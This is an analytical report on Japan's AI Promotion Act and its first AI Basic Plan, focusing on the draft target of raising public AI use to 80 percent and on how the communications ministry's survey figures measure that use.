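# Japan's goal of raising AI use to 80 percent of the population

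## Japan's AI law and its basic plan

On 5 December 2025, Jiji Press obtained a draft of Japan's first national plan for artificial intelligence. According to its report, *Japan Aims to Raise Public AI Use to 80 Pct*, the government wanted to raise the share of the public that uses AI to 50 percent and eventually to 80 percent, and to attract about 1 trillion yen in private investment. Kyodo News' report on the draft, *Japan aims to raise usage of AI to 80% to catch up* (2025), put the existing share at around 25 percent and the investment at 6.4 billion dollars. The Cabinet adopted the plan on 23 December, but the official English translation contains neither usage target.

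The Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), as adopted, presents AI as a remedy for three long-standing problems: population decline, weak domestic investment and stagnant wages. The same problems appear in the second plan, which the Cabinet Office (2026) published in July 2026. A Cabinet Office slide deck from that month, *ＡＩ政策の現状* (2026), gives figures for each problem over thirty years. The working-age population outside Tokyo fell by about a fifth, or 15 million people. Companies' capital investment within Japan stayed between 80 and 90 trillion yen. Real wages per head rose by about 3 percent, compared with about 50 percent in the United States.

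The slides pair each problem with an expected gain from AI. Robots, self-driving vehicles and AI would cut working hours by 17.2 percent on average, equal to the labour of about 12 million people, and would raise labour productivity by 1.3 percent a year. AI-related investment, for example in data centres, would triple from 0.4 trillion yen in 2024 to 1.2 trillion in 2029. These figures are forecasts. The saving worth 12 million workers is of the same order as the loss of 15 million, but the extra 0.8 trillion yen would add only about one percent to what companies already invest. Higher productivity would raise wages only if employers passed the gain on.

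### The AI Promotion Act

The plan's legal basis is the AI Promotion Act (Act No. 53 of 2025), a law to promote AI research, development and use. Official translations shorten its formal title to "AI Act", a name also used for the European Union's law. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the Japanese law on 28 May 2025. The government promulgated it on 4 June and brought the last parts into force on 1 September, according to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025), a slide deck of 20 November. The deck gives two reasons for the law: Japan was behind in developing and using AI, and many of its people were uneasy about the technology.

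A group of experts had called for such a law in December 2024. They wanted a stronger command centre in government, a national strategy set in law, and a way to ask domestic and foreign AI companies for information after serious incidents. They also warned that heavy regulation could stifle innovation, and wanted legal rules only where companies could not be expected to act on their own, according to Jiji Press' *AI事業者協力へ法整備 司令塔機能強化、国家戦略も* (2024). The Act follows that advice closely, and most of its 28 articles assign work to the government.

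Japanese Law Translation publishes the law's full text in English, titled *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025). The Act's purpose, under Article 1, is to improve citizens' lives and develop the economy by promoting AI research, development and use comprehensively and systematically. Article 2 defines the technology as artificial means of substituting for human cognition, inference and judgement, so the Act covers far more than generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code on request.

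Article 3 sets out the basic principles. The first paragraph links AI policy to two older framework laws, one on science and one on the digital society. Under the second paragraph, Japan is to keep the ability to research and develop AI itself and make its AI industry more competitive, partly for national security. The third calls for policy that runs from basic research through to everyday use, because the stages depend on one another. The fourth requires transparency and other safeguards because wrongful or careless use of AI can help criminals, leak personal information or infringe copyright. The last commits Japan to international cooperation and to seeking a leading role in it.

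The Act then gives each part of society a responsibility, some worded more strongly than others. The national government "is responsible" for making and carrying out AI policy, and is to promote the use of AI in its own offices (Article 4). Businesses that develop, provide or use AI are to "endeavor" to use it actively, and "must cooperate" with what the national and local governments do (Article 7). Under Article 8, which has the mildest wording, citizens are to endeavor "to deepen their understanding and interest" in AI technology and to cooperate with government measures. Japanese lawyers call a provision like this a duty of effort. The Act attaches no consequence to ignoring it and does not require citizens to use AI.

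An earlier draft of Article 8 referred to citizens' understanding of and interest in the *promotion* of AI research and development, which is government policy. Reviewers of the bill asked whether, for the general public as opposed to businesses, the drafters actually meant the technology itself. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（仮称）ご指摘事項とその対応について* (2025), a working paper dated 20 January, explains that officials then revised the text. The change is small, but it moved the article away from asking people to take an interest in a state programme. Article 15 gives the government the matching task of promoting education and public relations to spread this understanding.

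Two further articles deal with risk. Article 13 requires the government to issue guidelines, in line with international norms, for developing and using AI appropriately. Article 16 requires it to follow trends at home and abroad and to analyse cases where wrongful or inappropriate use of AI has violated citizens' rights. The government must then use its findings to guide, advise and inform developers, businesses and others.

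The strongest measures in the Act are guidance and advice. It has no penalties, no licensing and no power to order a product off the market. At a meeting on 2 June 2025 of the AI Strategy Council, an advisory body that predates the Act, one member conceded that this made enforcement weak but argued that it could also be an advantage. The member said that officials who can impose penalties have sometimes avoided doing so in unclear cases, whereas without penalties both officials and companies can raise problems early and look into the facts. The Cabinet Office's minutes of the meeting, *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025), do not name the speaker or any such case. The argument seems sound for questions that existing laws do not cover. It is weaker where a company has something to hide, since the company risks no fine under the Act by staying silent. The Cabinet Office describes the Act as an addition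 to the criminal code and the laws for particular industries, which still apply, so a fraudster who uses AI faces the same punishment as any other.

### Who draws up the plan

Article 18 requires the government to have an AI Basic Plan. Articles 19 to 26 set up the AI Strategic Headquarters, which drafts the plan, promotes its execution and coordinates AI policy across ministries. The headquarters is in effect the Cabinet, with the prime minister as chair, the chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI strategy as deputies, and every other minister as a member. It may request documents and explanations from ministries, local governments and public corporations, and from anyone else, including private companies, where it sees a particular need.

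The AI policy office in the Cabinet Office's Secretariat of Science, Technology and Innovation Policy drafts the plan. The Cabinet Office is the ministry that serves the prime minister on matters that cut across other ministries. The Headquarters, a body of some twenty politicians, does not do the drafting itself; its first meeting lasted twenty minutes and its third ten. A council of officials from the ministries concerned handles coordination below the level of ministers.

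The Expert Panel on AI Strategy provides outside advice. Its chair, Yutaka Matsuo, is a professor of engineering at the University of Tokyo who also chaired the AI Strategy Council. Seven of the panel's 16 members are executives from companies including Sony, NEC, the start-up Sakana AI and the data-centre operator Sakura Internet. Five are academics, two are practising lawyers, and the other two head the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which evaluates AI models, and a Tokyo centre that supports international work on AI. The Act does not mention the panel. The panel has influence because officials bring it their drafts and revise them afterwards.

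### From outline to Cabinet decision

The statute requires few procedural steps. The Headquarters prepares a draft, and the prime minister seeks a Cabinet decision on it and then publishes the plan without delay. The same steps apply to every later change. In 2025 the government added several more steps and still went from first outline to Cabinet decision in just over three months.

In June, Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba had set a deadline of autumn for the Headquarters and winter for the plan. On 12 September he opened the first meeting of the Headquarters and told ministers to begin work under four headings: using AI, creating AI, making AI more trustworthy and working alongside AI. Minoru Kiuchi, then minister for AI strategy, said that the government would review the plan at least once a year. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略本部（第１回）議事概要* (2025) records both statements. Officials had a first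 outline ready, the Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画骨子（たたき台）*, and the adopted plan kept its four chapters and four policies. A newspaper report of the same day, Asia News Network's *Japanese government's AI Basic Plan to promote use of AI in public* (2025), says the plan would go from the Headquarters to an expert panel, which would fill in the details, and then to the Cabinet before the end of the year.

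The expert panel first met on 19 September. In October Sanae Takaichi succeeded Ishiba as prime minister and Kimi Onoda took over AI strategy, with no visible break in the work. On 4 November the panel discussed the outline for two hours, spending much of that time on whether the plan should contain any numerical targets. Matsuo concluded that members broadly accepted the direction, and the panel agreed to set up six working groups for the period after the plan, according to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第２回） 議事概要* (2025). Later that month officials submitted a revised outline, the Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画骨子（案）*, to the Headquarters.

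The public then had one week, from 21 to 27 November, to comment, and submitted 603 comments on the plan and 352 on the Article 13 guidelines. Such consultations are voluntary for the government, and the short deadline has drawn complaints. When officials allowed less than a week for the second plan in June 2026, the Japan Association of New Economy, a business association, objected in *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* (2026) that nobody could gather industry's views in that time. It asked for about a month and said it had already made the same complaint about the guidelines.

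Officials presented the full draft to the expert panel on the afternoon of 5 December, the same day Jiji obtained its copy. The panel left the final wording to Matsuo. The guidelines went out for a second week of public comment, until 11 December, but the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第３回）議事概要* (2025) mentions no second round for the plan, so the public could apparently comment only on an outline of it. Officials took the draft to the governing Liberal Democratic Party's digital policy group on 10 December, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025).

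The Headquarters approved the plan without changes on 19 December, and the Cabinet approved it four days later. At the Headquarters meeting, Takaichi gave ministers seven instructions, the last of which was to expand the plan by the summer of 2026 with a roadmap for public and private investment.

### What the plan binds

A Cabinet decision commits the ministers who make it and, through them, their ministries. Under Article 18, the core of the plan is the measures the government should take. The plan lists the ministries responsible for each measure and, where there are several, marks the lead ministry with a double circle. For example, the Digital Agency leads on generative AI for civil servants, the industry ministry runs subsidies for small companies that introduce AI, and the Personal Information Protection Commission is to prepare an amendment to the data protection law. The Headquarters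 checks on progress.

The law and the plan have less control over budgets. Article 10 obliges the government to take the "necessary" financial measures but sets no sum or date, and the plan allots no money to its measures. A ministry can cite the plan when it asks the Finance Ministry for funds, and would find it awkward to request nothing for a task the Cabinet has assigned to it, but the yearly budget and the Diet still determine the amount. Some of the money came before the text of the first plan. At the meeting of 19 December, the health minister pointed to AI projects for medicine and nursing care in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025, and Takaichi said that the government's latest economic package already held more than 400 billion yen for AI. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略本部（第３回） 議事概要* (2025) records both remarks.

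The plan does not oblige citizens or companies to do anything. Kyodo News, which calls the draft "guidelines", describes it as "not legally binding". Article 7 comes closest to a legal duty, requiring businesses to cooperate with government measures, but it carries no sanction. At the panel's November meeting, Shinichi Yamaguchi, who studies the information society, warned that the passage for citizens in the draft guidelines sounded like a command and that people might take it for a duty, and he asked for softer language.

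A target of 80 percent could therefore only be a target for the government itself. Officials can subsidise, train, advertise and set an example, but people who still prefer not to use AI break no rule. In the Cabinet Office's plan, the Headquarters undertakes to "set appropriate benchmarks" for its follow-up and to revise the plan, in principle, every year.

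## How AI use is counted, and where Japan stood in 2025

Press reports on the draft plan relied on one survey from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (the communications ministry), which regulates telecoms and publishes a white paper on the field every summer. Jiji Press compared the targets of 50 and 80 percent with the share of people who had used generative AI: 26.7 percent in Japan, 68.8 percent in the United States and 81.2 percent in China. Kyodo News gave the same three figures, and its "around 25 percent" for Japan referred to fiscal 2024, which ended in March 2025.

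### An online panel of 1,030 people

The ministry published the results on 8 July 2025 in its 2025 white paper, *令和7年版 情報通信白書*. A survey company had put the questions to people signed up to its online panel in January and February 2025. It collected 1,030 valid answers in Japan and 520 each in the United States, Germany and China. The company set equal quotas by age, so the Japanese sample has 206 people in each ten-year group from ages 20–29 to 60–69, and nobody younger or older.

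Respondents chose between two answers, and the 26.7 percent are those who said they "use (or have used in the past)" some kind of generative AI service, in the English wording of the ministry's *Overview of the 2025 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan* (2026). Someone who typed a single question into ChatGPT in 2023 therefore counts the same as someone who works with it all day. The following year's white paper, *令和8年版 情報通信白書* (2026), gives the question as whether the respondent had ever used even one such service "at work or in daily life".

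Most of the Japanese users had tried chatbots. Among respondents, 24.0 percent had used a service that generates text, 7.5 percent one that makes images or video, and 5.3 percent one that writes code.

A year earlier the Japanese figure had been 9.1 percent, according to the ministry's *令和6年版 情報通信白書* (2024), so it had almost tripled. But the other three countries gained more in percentage points, and Japan fell further behind each of them.

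| Share who had ever used generative AI | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9.1% | 26.7% | 17.6 |
| Germany | 34.6% | 59.2% | 24.6 |
| United States | 46.3% | 68.8% | 22.5 |
| China | 56.3% | 81.2% | 24.9 |

Within Japan, use was highest among people in their twenties, at 44.7 percent, and lowest among those in their sixties, at 15.5 percent. It was 23.8 percent among people in their thirties, 29.6 percent among those in their forties and 19.9 percent among those in their fifties. With 206 people in each group, chance can move a result by about six points either way, even in a properly random sample, so people in their forties may not really have been ahead of those in their thirties. The margin for all 1,030 respondents is just under three points.

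The equal quotas also give young people too much weight, because Japan has far more people in their fifties than in their twenties. The ministry runs a separate home-visit survey of media habits, the *Survey on Information and Communication Media Usage Time and Information Behavior*, whose sample follows the age structure in the resident registers. It has 338 people in their fifties for every 218 in their twenties. Applying its age structure to the AI results lowers the Japanese figure from 26.7 to 25.8 percent. Kyodo more likely reached its "around 25 percent" by rounding than by this adjustment, although the adjusted figure is closer.

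### Why most people had not tried it

The ministry asked people who had never used a text service why they had not, and let them give more than one reason. Of these people, 40.4 percent saw no need for it in their life or work, 38.6 percent did not know how to use it and 18.3 percent found no service attractive. Fewer than one in ten chose any of the other reasons, which included cost, doubts about quality and fears about security. The two main reasons had also been common the year before in all five countries then surveyed, the fifth being Britain.

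Security scored low even though about 64 percent of all Japanese respondents in the same survey saw a risk that information they entered might leak to third parties. Apparently many people worry about AI, but those who have not tried it hold back mostly because they have no use for it or do not know where to start.

In the sample, 76 percent of people had never used a text service, and about 29 percent of the whole sample had never used one and did not know how. If all of that 29 percent had learned and started, use would have risen from 24 to 53 percent, just past the first target. A course or help from a relative might be enough for many of them.

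About 31 percent of all people had never used AI and saw no need to. To reach 80 percent, the share who have never used it can be no more than 20 percent, so at least a third of this group would have to change their minds. Lessons are less likely to help them, since people can know how a chatbot works and still have no use for it.

The ministry also asked about willingness to use AI for eight purposes, and looking things up was the most popular. 12.8 percent of respondents already used AI for this, 28.0 percent were keen to, and 35.0 percent would consider it under certain conditions. Even if everyone open to the idea went on to do it, the total would be about 76 percent, slightly short of the 80 percent goal. Stated intentions are a poor predictor of actual use, though, and people who have never tried a tool can easily misjudge whether they would want it.

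### How far the country comparison can be trusted

Using the same design in all four countries at the same time strengthens the ministry's comparison. An error that affects every country equally would leave the gaps between them more or less intact, but several of the likely errors affect some countries more than others.

The survey panel is one source of error. People who answer online questionnaires for a survey company are probably more likely than their neighbours to have tried a chatbot. This raises the figure in every country, but most where panel members differ most from the rest of the population. In China, rural and older people are less often online and a panel is likely to lean towards educated city dwellers, so the gap between Japan and China is probably smaller than 54 points. The effect on Japan's gaps with Germany and the United States is harder to guess and may be slight.

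Results for teenagers, whom the 2025 survey left out, suggest how large the panel effect can be. The Children and Families Agency surveyed 5,000 people aged 10 to 17 in November and December 2025, and more than 60 percent gave valid answers. Jiji Press' *46 Pct of Japanese High School Students Use Generative AI* reports that, among internet users, 46.2 percent of high school students and 30.8 percent of junior high school students had used generative AI. A few weeks later, the communications ministry's panel included 15- to 19-year-olds for the first time, and 91.7 percent of them had used it. The two age ranges overlap only in part and the questions may have differed, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a result about twice the high school figure.

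The ministry's yearly *Communication Usage Trend Survey* is a better way to count people. It selects households at random from the resident registers and contacts them by post. In August 2025 the ministry contacted 40,592 households and received 17,916 valid replies. The survey's published list of online activities includes email and auctions, but not generative AI.

Leaving out older people works in the opposite direction from the panel effect. An article on the following year's survey, *生成AI利用者この1年で倍増 中国、米国、ドイツとの差依然大* (2026), explains that the ministry excluded people of 70 and over, and children under 15, to get enough respondents. In the ministry's postal survey of August 2025, 91.2 percent of people in their sixties used the internet, compared with 71.9 percent of those in their seventies and 37.1 percent of those aged 80 or more. AI use among people of 70 and over is presumably well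 below the 15.5 percent for people in their sixties. Japan has the oldest population of the four countries, so including this group would lower its figure the most, and the true gaps would be wider than the published ones.

Including teenagers would raise the figure in each country, but less in Japan, which has relatively few of them. The equal age quotas also overstate Japan's figure, by about one point according to the estimate above. In a younger country, correcting for the quotas would lower the figure less or could even raise it.

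Counting everyone who has ever used AI probably also hides part of the gap, because it does not show how often they use it. When the ministry reported on frequency in 2026, Japanese users were the least likely of the four nationalities to use AI almost every day, so Japan was further behind in habitual use than in having ever used it. The same was probably true in early 2025. People may also not recognise AI when it is part of a search engine or a phone. This lowers the count everywhere, and there is no good reason to think that it favours one country.

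Some of these errors exaggerate the gaps and others shrink them, but none looks large enough to erase a difference of 32 points with Germany or 42 with the United States, so the ranking is credible. Japan's 26.7 percent in early 2025 was below the 34.6 percent that Germany had reached a year earlier, which supports the claim that Japan was more than a year behind. An online panel is not accurate enough to support precise statements, such as that the Chinese use AI three times as much as the Japanese.

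### Four meanings of "AI use"

Raising AI use could mean getting more people to try it, getting more people to use it regularly in private life, getting more people to use it at work, or getting more companies to adopt it. Japan's 2025 figures differ a good deal across these four measures.

The 26.7 percent figure is the share of people who have **tried AI**. This is the easiest of the four measures to raise because it can hardly fall. Someone who tries a chatbot once and gives up still counts as a user from then on.

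The 2025 figures do not directly measure regular private use of AI. The closest figures are for particular purposes, with 12.8 percent of respondents saying they already used AI to look things up, 10.0 percent to summarise or translate, and 5.1 percent to hold a conversation. These answers do not separate private use from work use or show how often people use AI. The groups overlap, but the total who used AI for at least one purpose must be somewhat higher than 12.8 percent. Regular private use was probably nearer to a tenth of people in the surveyed age range than to a quarter.

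**Use at work.** In the survey reported in the white paper, 55.2 percent of managers in Japan said their company used generative AI for at least one kind of task, compared with more than 90 percent in each of the other three countries. In Japan, 47.3 percent said their company used it to help with emails, minutes and documents. A company counts even if only a handful of its employees use the technology, so the survey does not show how many workers use it.

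The sample also favours companies that are likely to use AI. The ministry surveyed only managers at companies that had at least ten employees and had begun to digitalise by 2024. It calculated the 55.2 percent only from managers who knew their company's policy on AI. Of the 515 Japanese managers, 372 worked for large companies, although small and medium-sized ones make up nearly all of Japan's businesses. The proportion was even higher in China, at 272 out of 309, which probably widens the gap between the two countries.

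In the same survey, 49.7 percent of Japanese managers said their company had a policy of using generative AI, either actively or in limited areas, up from 42.7 percent a year before. The share was about 34 percent among small and medium-sized companies and 56 percent among large ones.

In August 2025 the ministry's postal survey, which used a broader sample, found that 27.3 percent of companies with 100 or more employees had introduced systems or services such as AI or the internet of things (networks of connected sensors and machines) to collect and analyse data. The figure had been 18.4 percent a year earlier. It was 52.3 percent in finance and insurance but 18.1 percent in transport and postal services. This question also measures AI use imprecisely, because it includes companies that have sensors but no AI and may miss those whose staff only use a chatbot. Still, the survey covers only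 fairly large companies and gives about half the rate that the panel of managers suggests.

Press reports gave the draft's 50 and 80 percent targets alongside figures for having tried generative AI. By that measure, a person counts as a user after a free trial or one school lesson. The other three measures matter more if the aim is to save labour or raise productivity. In 2025 they were either lower or based on a sample of companies that already favoured the technology.

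### What the percentages mean in people

Japan has about 123 million people, about 75 million of them aged 20 to 69, the age range covered by the 2025 survey. The same percentage is a very different number of people depending on which group it refers to.

| Share | Of the whole population | Of people aged 20 to 69 |
|---|---|---|
| 26.7% | 33 million | 20 million |
| 50% | 62 million | 38 million |
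| 80% | 98 million | 60 million |

The survey supports only the estimate of 20 million users. The total would reach 33 million only if children and people over 69 used AI as much as everyone else. If none of them used it, the 20 million users would be 16 percent of the population, so the true share at the start of 2025 was probably between 16 and 27 percent.

The age range matters even more for the targets, but neither Jiji nor Kyodo specified one. Going from 26.7 to 80 percent means 40 million new users among people aged 20 to 69, or about 65 million across the whole population. Even if everyone aged 20 to 69 used AI, they would make up only 61 percent of the population, so reaching 80 percent would require another 23 million users from the 48 million people who are younger or older.

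## The December 2025 draft: the targets and the reasons for them

The usage targets became public on 2 December 2025, when Kyodo News reported on the draft. Kyodo's Japanese story, *国民の生成AI利用、将来8割 政府の初基本計画案、全容判明* (2025), says the draft reflected discussions as of 1 December and that officials would keep revising it with expert advice. Jiji Press obtained its copy on 5 December and published its story the next day. The two agencies may have seen different versions, but their figures match.

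Some accounts mistakenly place the draft in January 2026, probably because the Cabinet Office issued the English translation of the adopted plan in the middle of that month. Coverage abroad made the draft look more official than it was. On 7 December, TRT World wrote in *Japan unveils plan to boost AI use to 80 percent of population* (2025) that the government had "unveiled" it, although the details came from Jiji's copy.

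### What the agencies reported

Kyodo reported that the draft included other plans besides the two usage targets and the 1 trillion yen of private investment. Central and local governments would lead the way in bringing AI into health care, finance, farming, forestry and fisheries. The government would also promote physical AI, which acts through robots and other machines, and work with companies to build data centres and power supply. It would strengthen Japan's AI Safety Institute and investigate cases of misuse.

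Jiji reported that the draft treated AI as social infrastructure, "an intellectual foundation and an execution platform". The phrase seems to mean that people would rely on AI for knowledge and for getting tasks done. According to a longer version of the Jiji story, summarised in The Legal Wire's *Japan unveils draft AI plan, aiming to raise public AI use*, all ministries and eventually all government employees were to use AI. Developers, users, chip makers and cloud companies would work together to sell abroad and reduce Japan's deficit in digital trade.

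Neither agency reported a deadline, which makes it hard to tell how ambitious the targets were. Kyodo's Japanese story describes 50 percent as a near-term target and 80 percent as a later one. If the share of people who had ever used generative AI kept rising by 17.6 points a year, as in the communications ministry's latest survey, it would pass 50 percent in mid-2026 and 80 percent in early 2028 without any new policy. The 50 percent target was therefore not very ambitious. The 80 percent target was probably much harder than this projection suggests, because growth usually slows once the most willing people have started.

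Neither agency defined use either. Kyodo wrote of "individual usage" of generative AI and Jiji of the "AI utilization rate among the public". Both set the targets beside the ministry's 26.7 percent, so the targets presumably use the same measure, which counts anyone who has tried generative AI once. Kyodo and Jiji also didn't explain why the targets were 50 and 80 percent. China's figure in the survey was 81.2 percent, and Kyodo's headline was about catching up with "global peers", so the higher target may be China's level rounded down.

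### From use to development

Jiji reported that the draft stressed higher use "with a view to developing Japan's own AI technologies". The draft that the Cabinet Office published that week contains neither usage target, but it explains this reasoning at greater length. According to that draft, Japan makes little use of AI and has fallen behind in developing it. If the whole of society tries AI, people will run into problems that existing systems do not solve, and Japanese developers can build AI that solves them. Wider use also brings together data and trains people. With stronger AI of its own, Japan would depend less on other countries and could shrink its digital deficit.

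Officials call this the cycle from use to development, and the idea predates the targets. Kiuchi, then the minister, told the expert panel at its first meeting in September that Japan should first try using AI and then produce innovation from it, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes. An extract from the second plan, which the Cabinet Secretariat published in 2026, repeats the idea.

The ministry's survey provides good evidence that Japan used AI less than the United States, China or Germany. But in November one panel member, Masaya Mori, chief AI officer of the advertising group Hakuhodo DY, said that use had already spread widely in every generation. The survey's low figure for people in their sixties makes this hard to accept.

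There is much less evidence that low use *holds back development*. In a September talk, *AIの現状と課題*, Shoji Watanabe (2025) attributed Japan's lag in developing AI to too little investment, too few skilled people, a failed policy of concentrating resources on chosen fields, a lack of systems thinking, the Japanese language, a shortage of training data and national caution. Watanabe did not list low use, but did say that using AI builds up data, which improves the ability to develop it. Mori told the panel that private investment in AI was about ten times as high in China as in Japan, and about a hundred times as high in the United States. A gap of that size could explain most of the lag on its own.

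Germany also fits the argument poorly. Germans in the survey were more than twice as likely as Japanese to have used generative AI, yet Jiji and Kyodo name only the United States and China as leaders in development. In those two countries, development may partly explain high use, since people there had early access to products that local companies had made in their own language. Low use may well have slowed Japanese developers, but it looks like one of several causes and probably not the largest.

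### What wider use would produce

Using AI leaves records of what people ask and which answers they accept, and developers can use these to improve their systems. But the records stay with whoever runs the service. The data that the draft counts as Japan's strength comes instead from industry, medicine and research. Mori's examples were manufacturers' engineering data and the know-how of experienced workers, much of which nobody has written down. He argued that the large American technology companies had not organised this kind of data either, so Japan could get ahead.

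To create such data, a factory has to record its know-how, put documents into a form that software can read and agree on who may see them. Giving staff a chatbot does not do this. In November Mori proposed a target for this work, such as making 90 percent of work documents ready for AI within two years. At the end of that meeting Onoda, the new minister, said that many problems arise before any use can begin, such as how to teach AI from material that exists only on paper. The draft accordingly has separate measures for collecting data and sharing it between organisations. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office said that a cycle of data preparation starting from workplace use still had to be created.

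Demand for AI helps Japanese developers only if customers choose their products. Kunihiro Tanaka, president of Sakura Internet, told the panel that more use of AI in the public sector would give domestic AI companies more opportunities. His company would stand to gain, but his point is sound because a ministry can consider a supplier's nationality, which few private chatbot users do.

The argument is strongest on skills. A person who learns to use AI well keeps the skill whichever company made the product, and can take it to a Japanese employer or start a business. Yoshihiro Kawahara, a professor of engineering at the University of Tokyo, warned the panel that it was not enough to increase the number of people who can use AI. In his view, small technical refinements soon go out of date, and Japan needs experts in other fields who can solve real problems with AI, a skill that takes far more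 than a first try to learn.

### Whether Japan could build on it

Even with data, customers and skilled people, Japanese companies would have to compete with much richer ones. But according to the draft, competition has shifted from the amount invested in foundation models, the large general models that other AI products are built on, to turning AI into something of practical value. Japan could therefore recover from its late start, because it has a very broad range of industries where it can do this.

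Several panel members with industry experience supported a version of this view. Ren Ito, a co-founder of Sakana AI, said that entering the field no longer always took hundreds of billions or trillions of yen, and that developers could now make new models out of existing ones. Yohei Sadoshima, who runs the creative agency Cork, thought Japan could compete through small models for particular industries and parts of its culture, while the United States and China led in giant ones. At the December meeting, Hiroaki Kitano, chief technology fellow at Sony, called it unrealistic to expect Japan suddenly to produce a company like the American giants and recommended building on open models with other countries, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes.

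This makes the goal more plausible but smaller. Specialised Japanese AI could earn money in factories, hospitals or animation and still leave the general chatbot market to foreign companies. Kitano had also pointed out that fluency in Japanese would not be enough for Japanese companies that operate worldwide.

Domestic AI would also reduce dependence only in part. It would keep more data and service fees in the country and give Japan an alternative if a foreign supplier withdrew. But the economy ministry told the panel that it was working to secure GPUs, the processors used to train and run large models, and American companies design most of these. If Japanese models run on imported processors, the digital deficit might fall as Japan pays less for foreign services, but part of the saving might be spent on importing equipment.

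### The problem of foreign chatbots

The best-known chatbots in Japan, above all ChatGPT, belong to American companies. If another 50 percent of the population starts using them, more money and data may go abroad, which is the opposite of what the draft promises.

In October, a few weeks before the draft, Tsuruoka (2025) warned that Japan's digital deficit could widen further if the country came to rely entirely on foreign AI. The deficit is what Japan pays abroad for services such as cloud computing, online advertising and video, less what it earns from them. Tsuruoka's presentation, *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ*, from the economy ministry's office for AI industry strategy, put the deficit at 6.7 trillion yen in 2024. Tsuruoka also thought AI could give Japan an opening, because it was changing which companies earn the profits.

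If one in ten of the 40 million new users needed among people aged 20 to 69 paid an American company 20 dollars a month, a common price in 2025, the total would be roughly 150 billion yen a year, or 2 percent of the 2024 deficit. If all of them paid, it would be roughly 1.5 trillion yen, more than a fifth of the deficit. Most people use the free versions, so private use alone is unlikely to change the deficit much. Companies are a bigger concern because they pay for each employee or for the amount of text they process, and often for cloud services too.

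Yosuke Okada, chief executive of the AI company ABEJA, told the panel in November that using foreign AI carries a risk of data leaks, but he did not conclude that people should avoid it. He wanted government offices to use several AI systems according to how sensitive the task was, and suggested a numerical target for how well they did this. Ito also argued for using several models, to avoid relying too much on one. Akiko Murakami, the head of AISI, worried that a country relying on foreign AI would also absorb other countries' culture.

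Ministers shared the concern about dependence. In October officials told Kyodo News that the plan would warn against relying too much on foreign companies for AI that "would determine our national power" (*Japan to promote domestic AI development for national security*, 2025). According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, Yoshimasa Hayashi, the communications minister, told the AI Strategic Headquarters on 19 December that Japan needed trustworthy AI with a strong knowledge of Japan to avoid depending too much on foreign generative AI.

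The government's response is to raise use and build up domestic supply at the same time. The draft includes measures for sharing data between organisations, for models that reflect Japanese culture and customs, and for AI in fields where Japan is already strong. The economy ministry's GENIAC programme had been helping generative AI developers obtain computing power and data since February 2024. The government can also use its own purchases to support domestic supply. The Digital Agency selects Japanese language models for GENAI, the government's AI platform for its employees, to protect the country's autonomy, according to its slides *ガバメントAI源内の展開状況* (2026).

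This is a reasonable reply for ministries, hospitals and factories, because they sign contracts that can settle who keeps the data and which supplier gets the money. It does little about a student who opens ChatGPT at home, whom the usage target also counts. Japan could therefore reach 80 percent without getting any closer to having its own AI, since someone who asks an American chatbot for a recipe raises the percentage but gives Japanese developers almost nothing. Good progress in specialised AI could also hardly change the percentage. For example, a hospital that helps a Japanese company train a model on its scans does exactly what the draft hopes for without raising it.

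### Why set a target for use at all

A single percentage is a practical target for a government because every ministry can work towards it, the public can understand it, and the communications ministry already publishes a suitable figure each summer, together with those of other countries. It also suits a government that wants to show it is catching up. Economy minister Ryosei Akazawa told the Headquarters on 19 December that he wanted to help make Japan the country with the highest share of AI use in the world. The plan's official slogan is instead about how easy it is to develop and use AI in Japan.

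The expert panel had debated numerical targets on 4 November, a month before the press saw the draft. Mori wanted targets for every generation and a realistic path to 100 percent use among government employees. Yamaguchi and the chair, Matsuo, thought targets could advance policy if the government examined why it missed any. The Cabinet Office's minutes also record several objections.

Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo feared that a simple target would make using AI an end in itself and lead organisations to introduce it as a formality. She preferred to count the practical examples that organisations share. The lawyer Atsushi Okada expected a target to draw money and staff towards whatever it measured and away from important things it didn't measure. He also thought the figures might soon be out of date because the field moves so fast. Shinnosuke Fukuoka, also a lawyer, preferred indicators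 that officials could revise, because missing a fixed target tends to lead to arguments about blame. For AI use, he proposed measuring how often people use it, how long their sessions last and how many hours of training they receive. Yamaguchi wanted to know how actively people use AI and whether the gaps between groups are closing.

These concerns matter most if the target counts everyone who has ever tried AI. Suppose one programme persuades 1,000 people who have never used AI to ask a chatbot one question, and another teaches 1,000 occasional users to save an hour every day. The first adds 1,000 people to the count and the second adds none, although only the second saves labour. An official who has to reach 80 percent would fund the first, which is also cheaper. Such a target would favour town hall demonstrations and one-off school lessons over long courses for people who already use AI.

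Counting first tries still has some value, because people have to try AI before they can make a habit of it. Progress towards 50 percent would show whether people were following the draft's slogan to "try using AI". The measure becomes less useful to the government as the share rises, because what people do with AI after the first attempt then matters more.

When the panel met again on 5 December, several members asked for measures of results. Ito wanted evidence that AI had changed how people work, and Atsushi Okada wanted to know how far it had raised productivity or created something new. Murakami accepted the adoption rate among companies and public offices as a benchmark, provided that officials also tracked whether workloads fell. Such results are harder to measure than a yes-or-no answer in a survey, and AI's effect is difficult to separate from other changes in a workplace. But they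 are more directly related to the labour shortage and stagnant wages that the plan is supposed to address.

### Criticism over misuse

Kyodo reported in English at the time that unnamed critics found the draft short on detail about measures against the misuse of AI. In its Japanese story, Kyodo called the measures abstract and added that their effectiveness could become an issue.

The published draft largely supports this. It provides for studies of deepfakes (fake AI-generated images, video or audio of people) and their effect on daily life, a police response to fraud and cyberattacks that use AI, and support for technology that can recognise AI-generated content, for instance through digital watermarks. The draft names the ministries responsible for each item but gives no dates or budgets, and it does not explain which acts existing law fails to cover.

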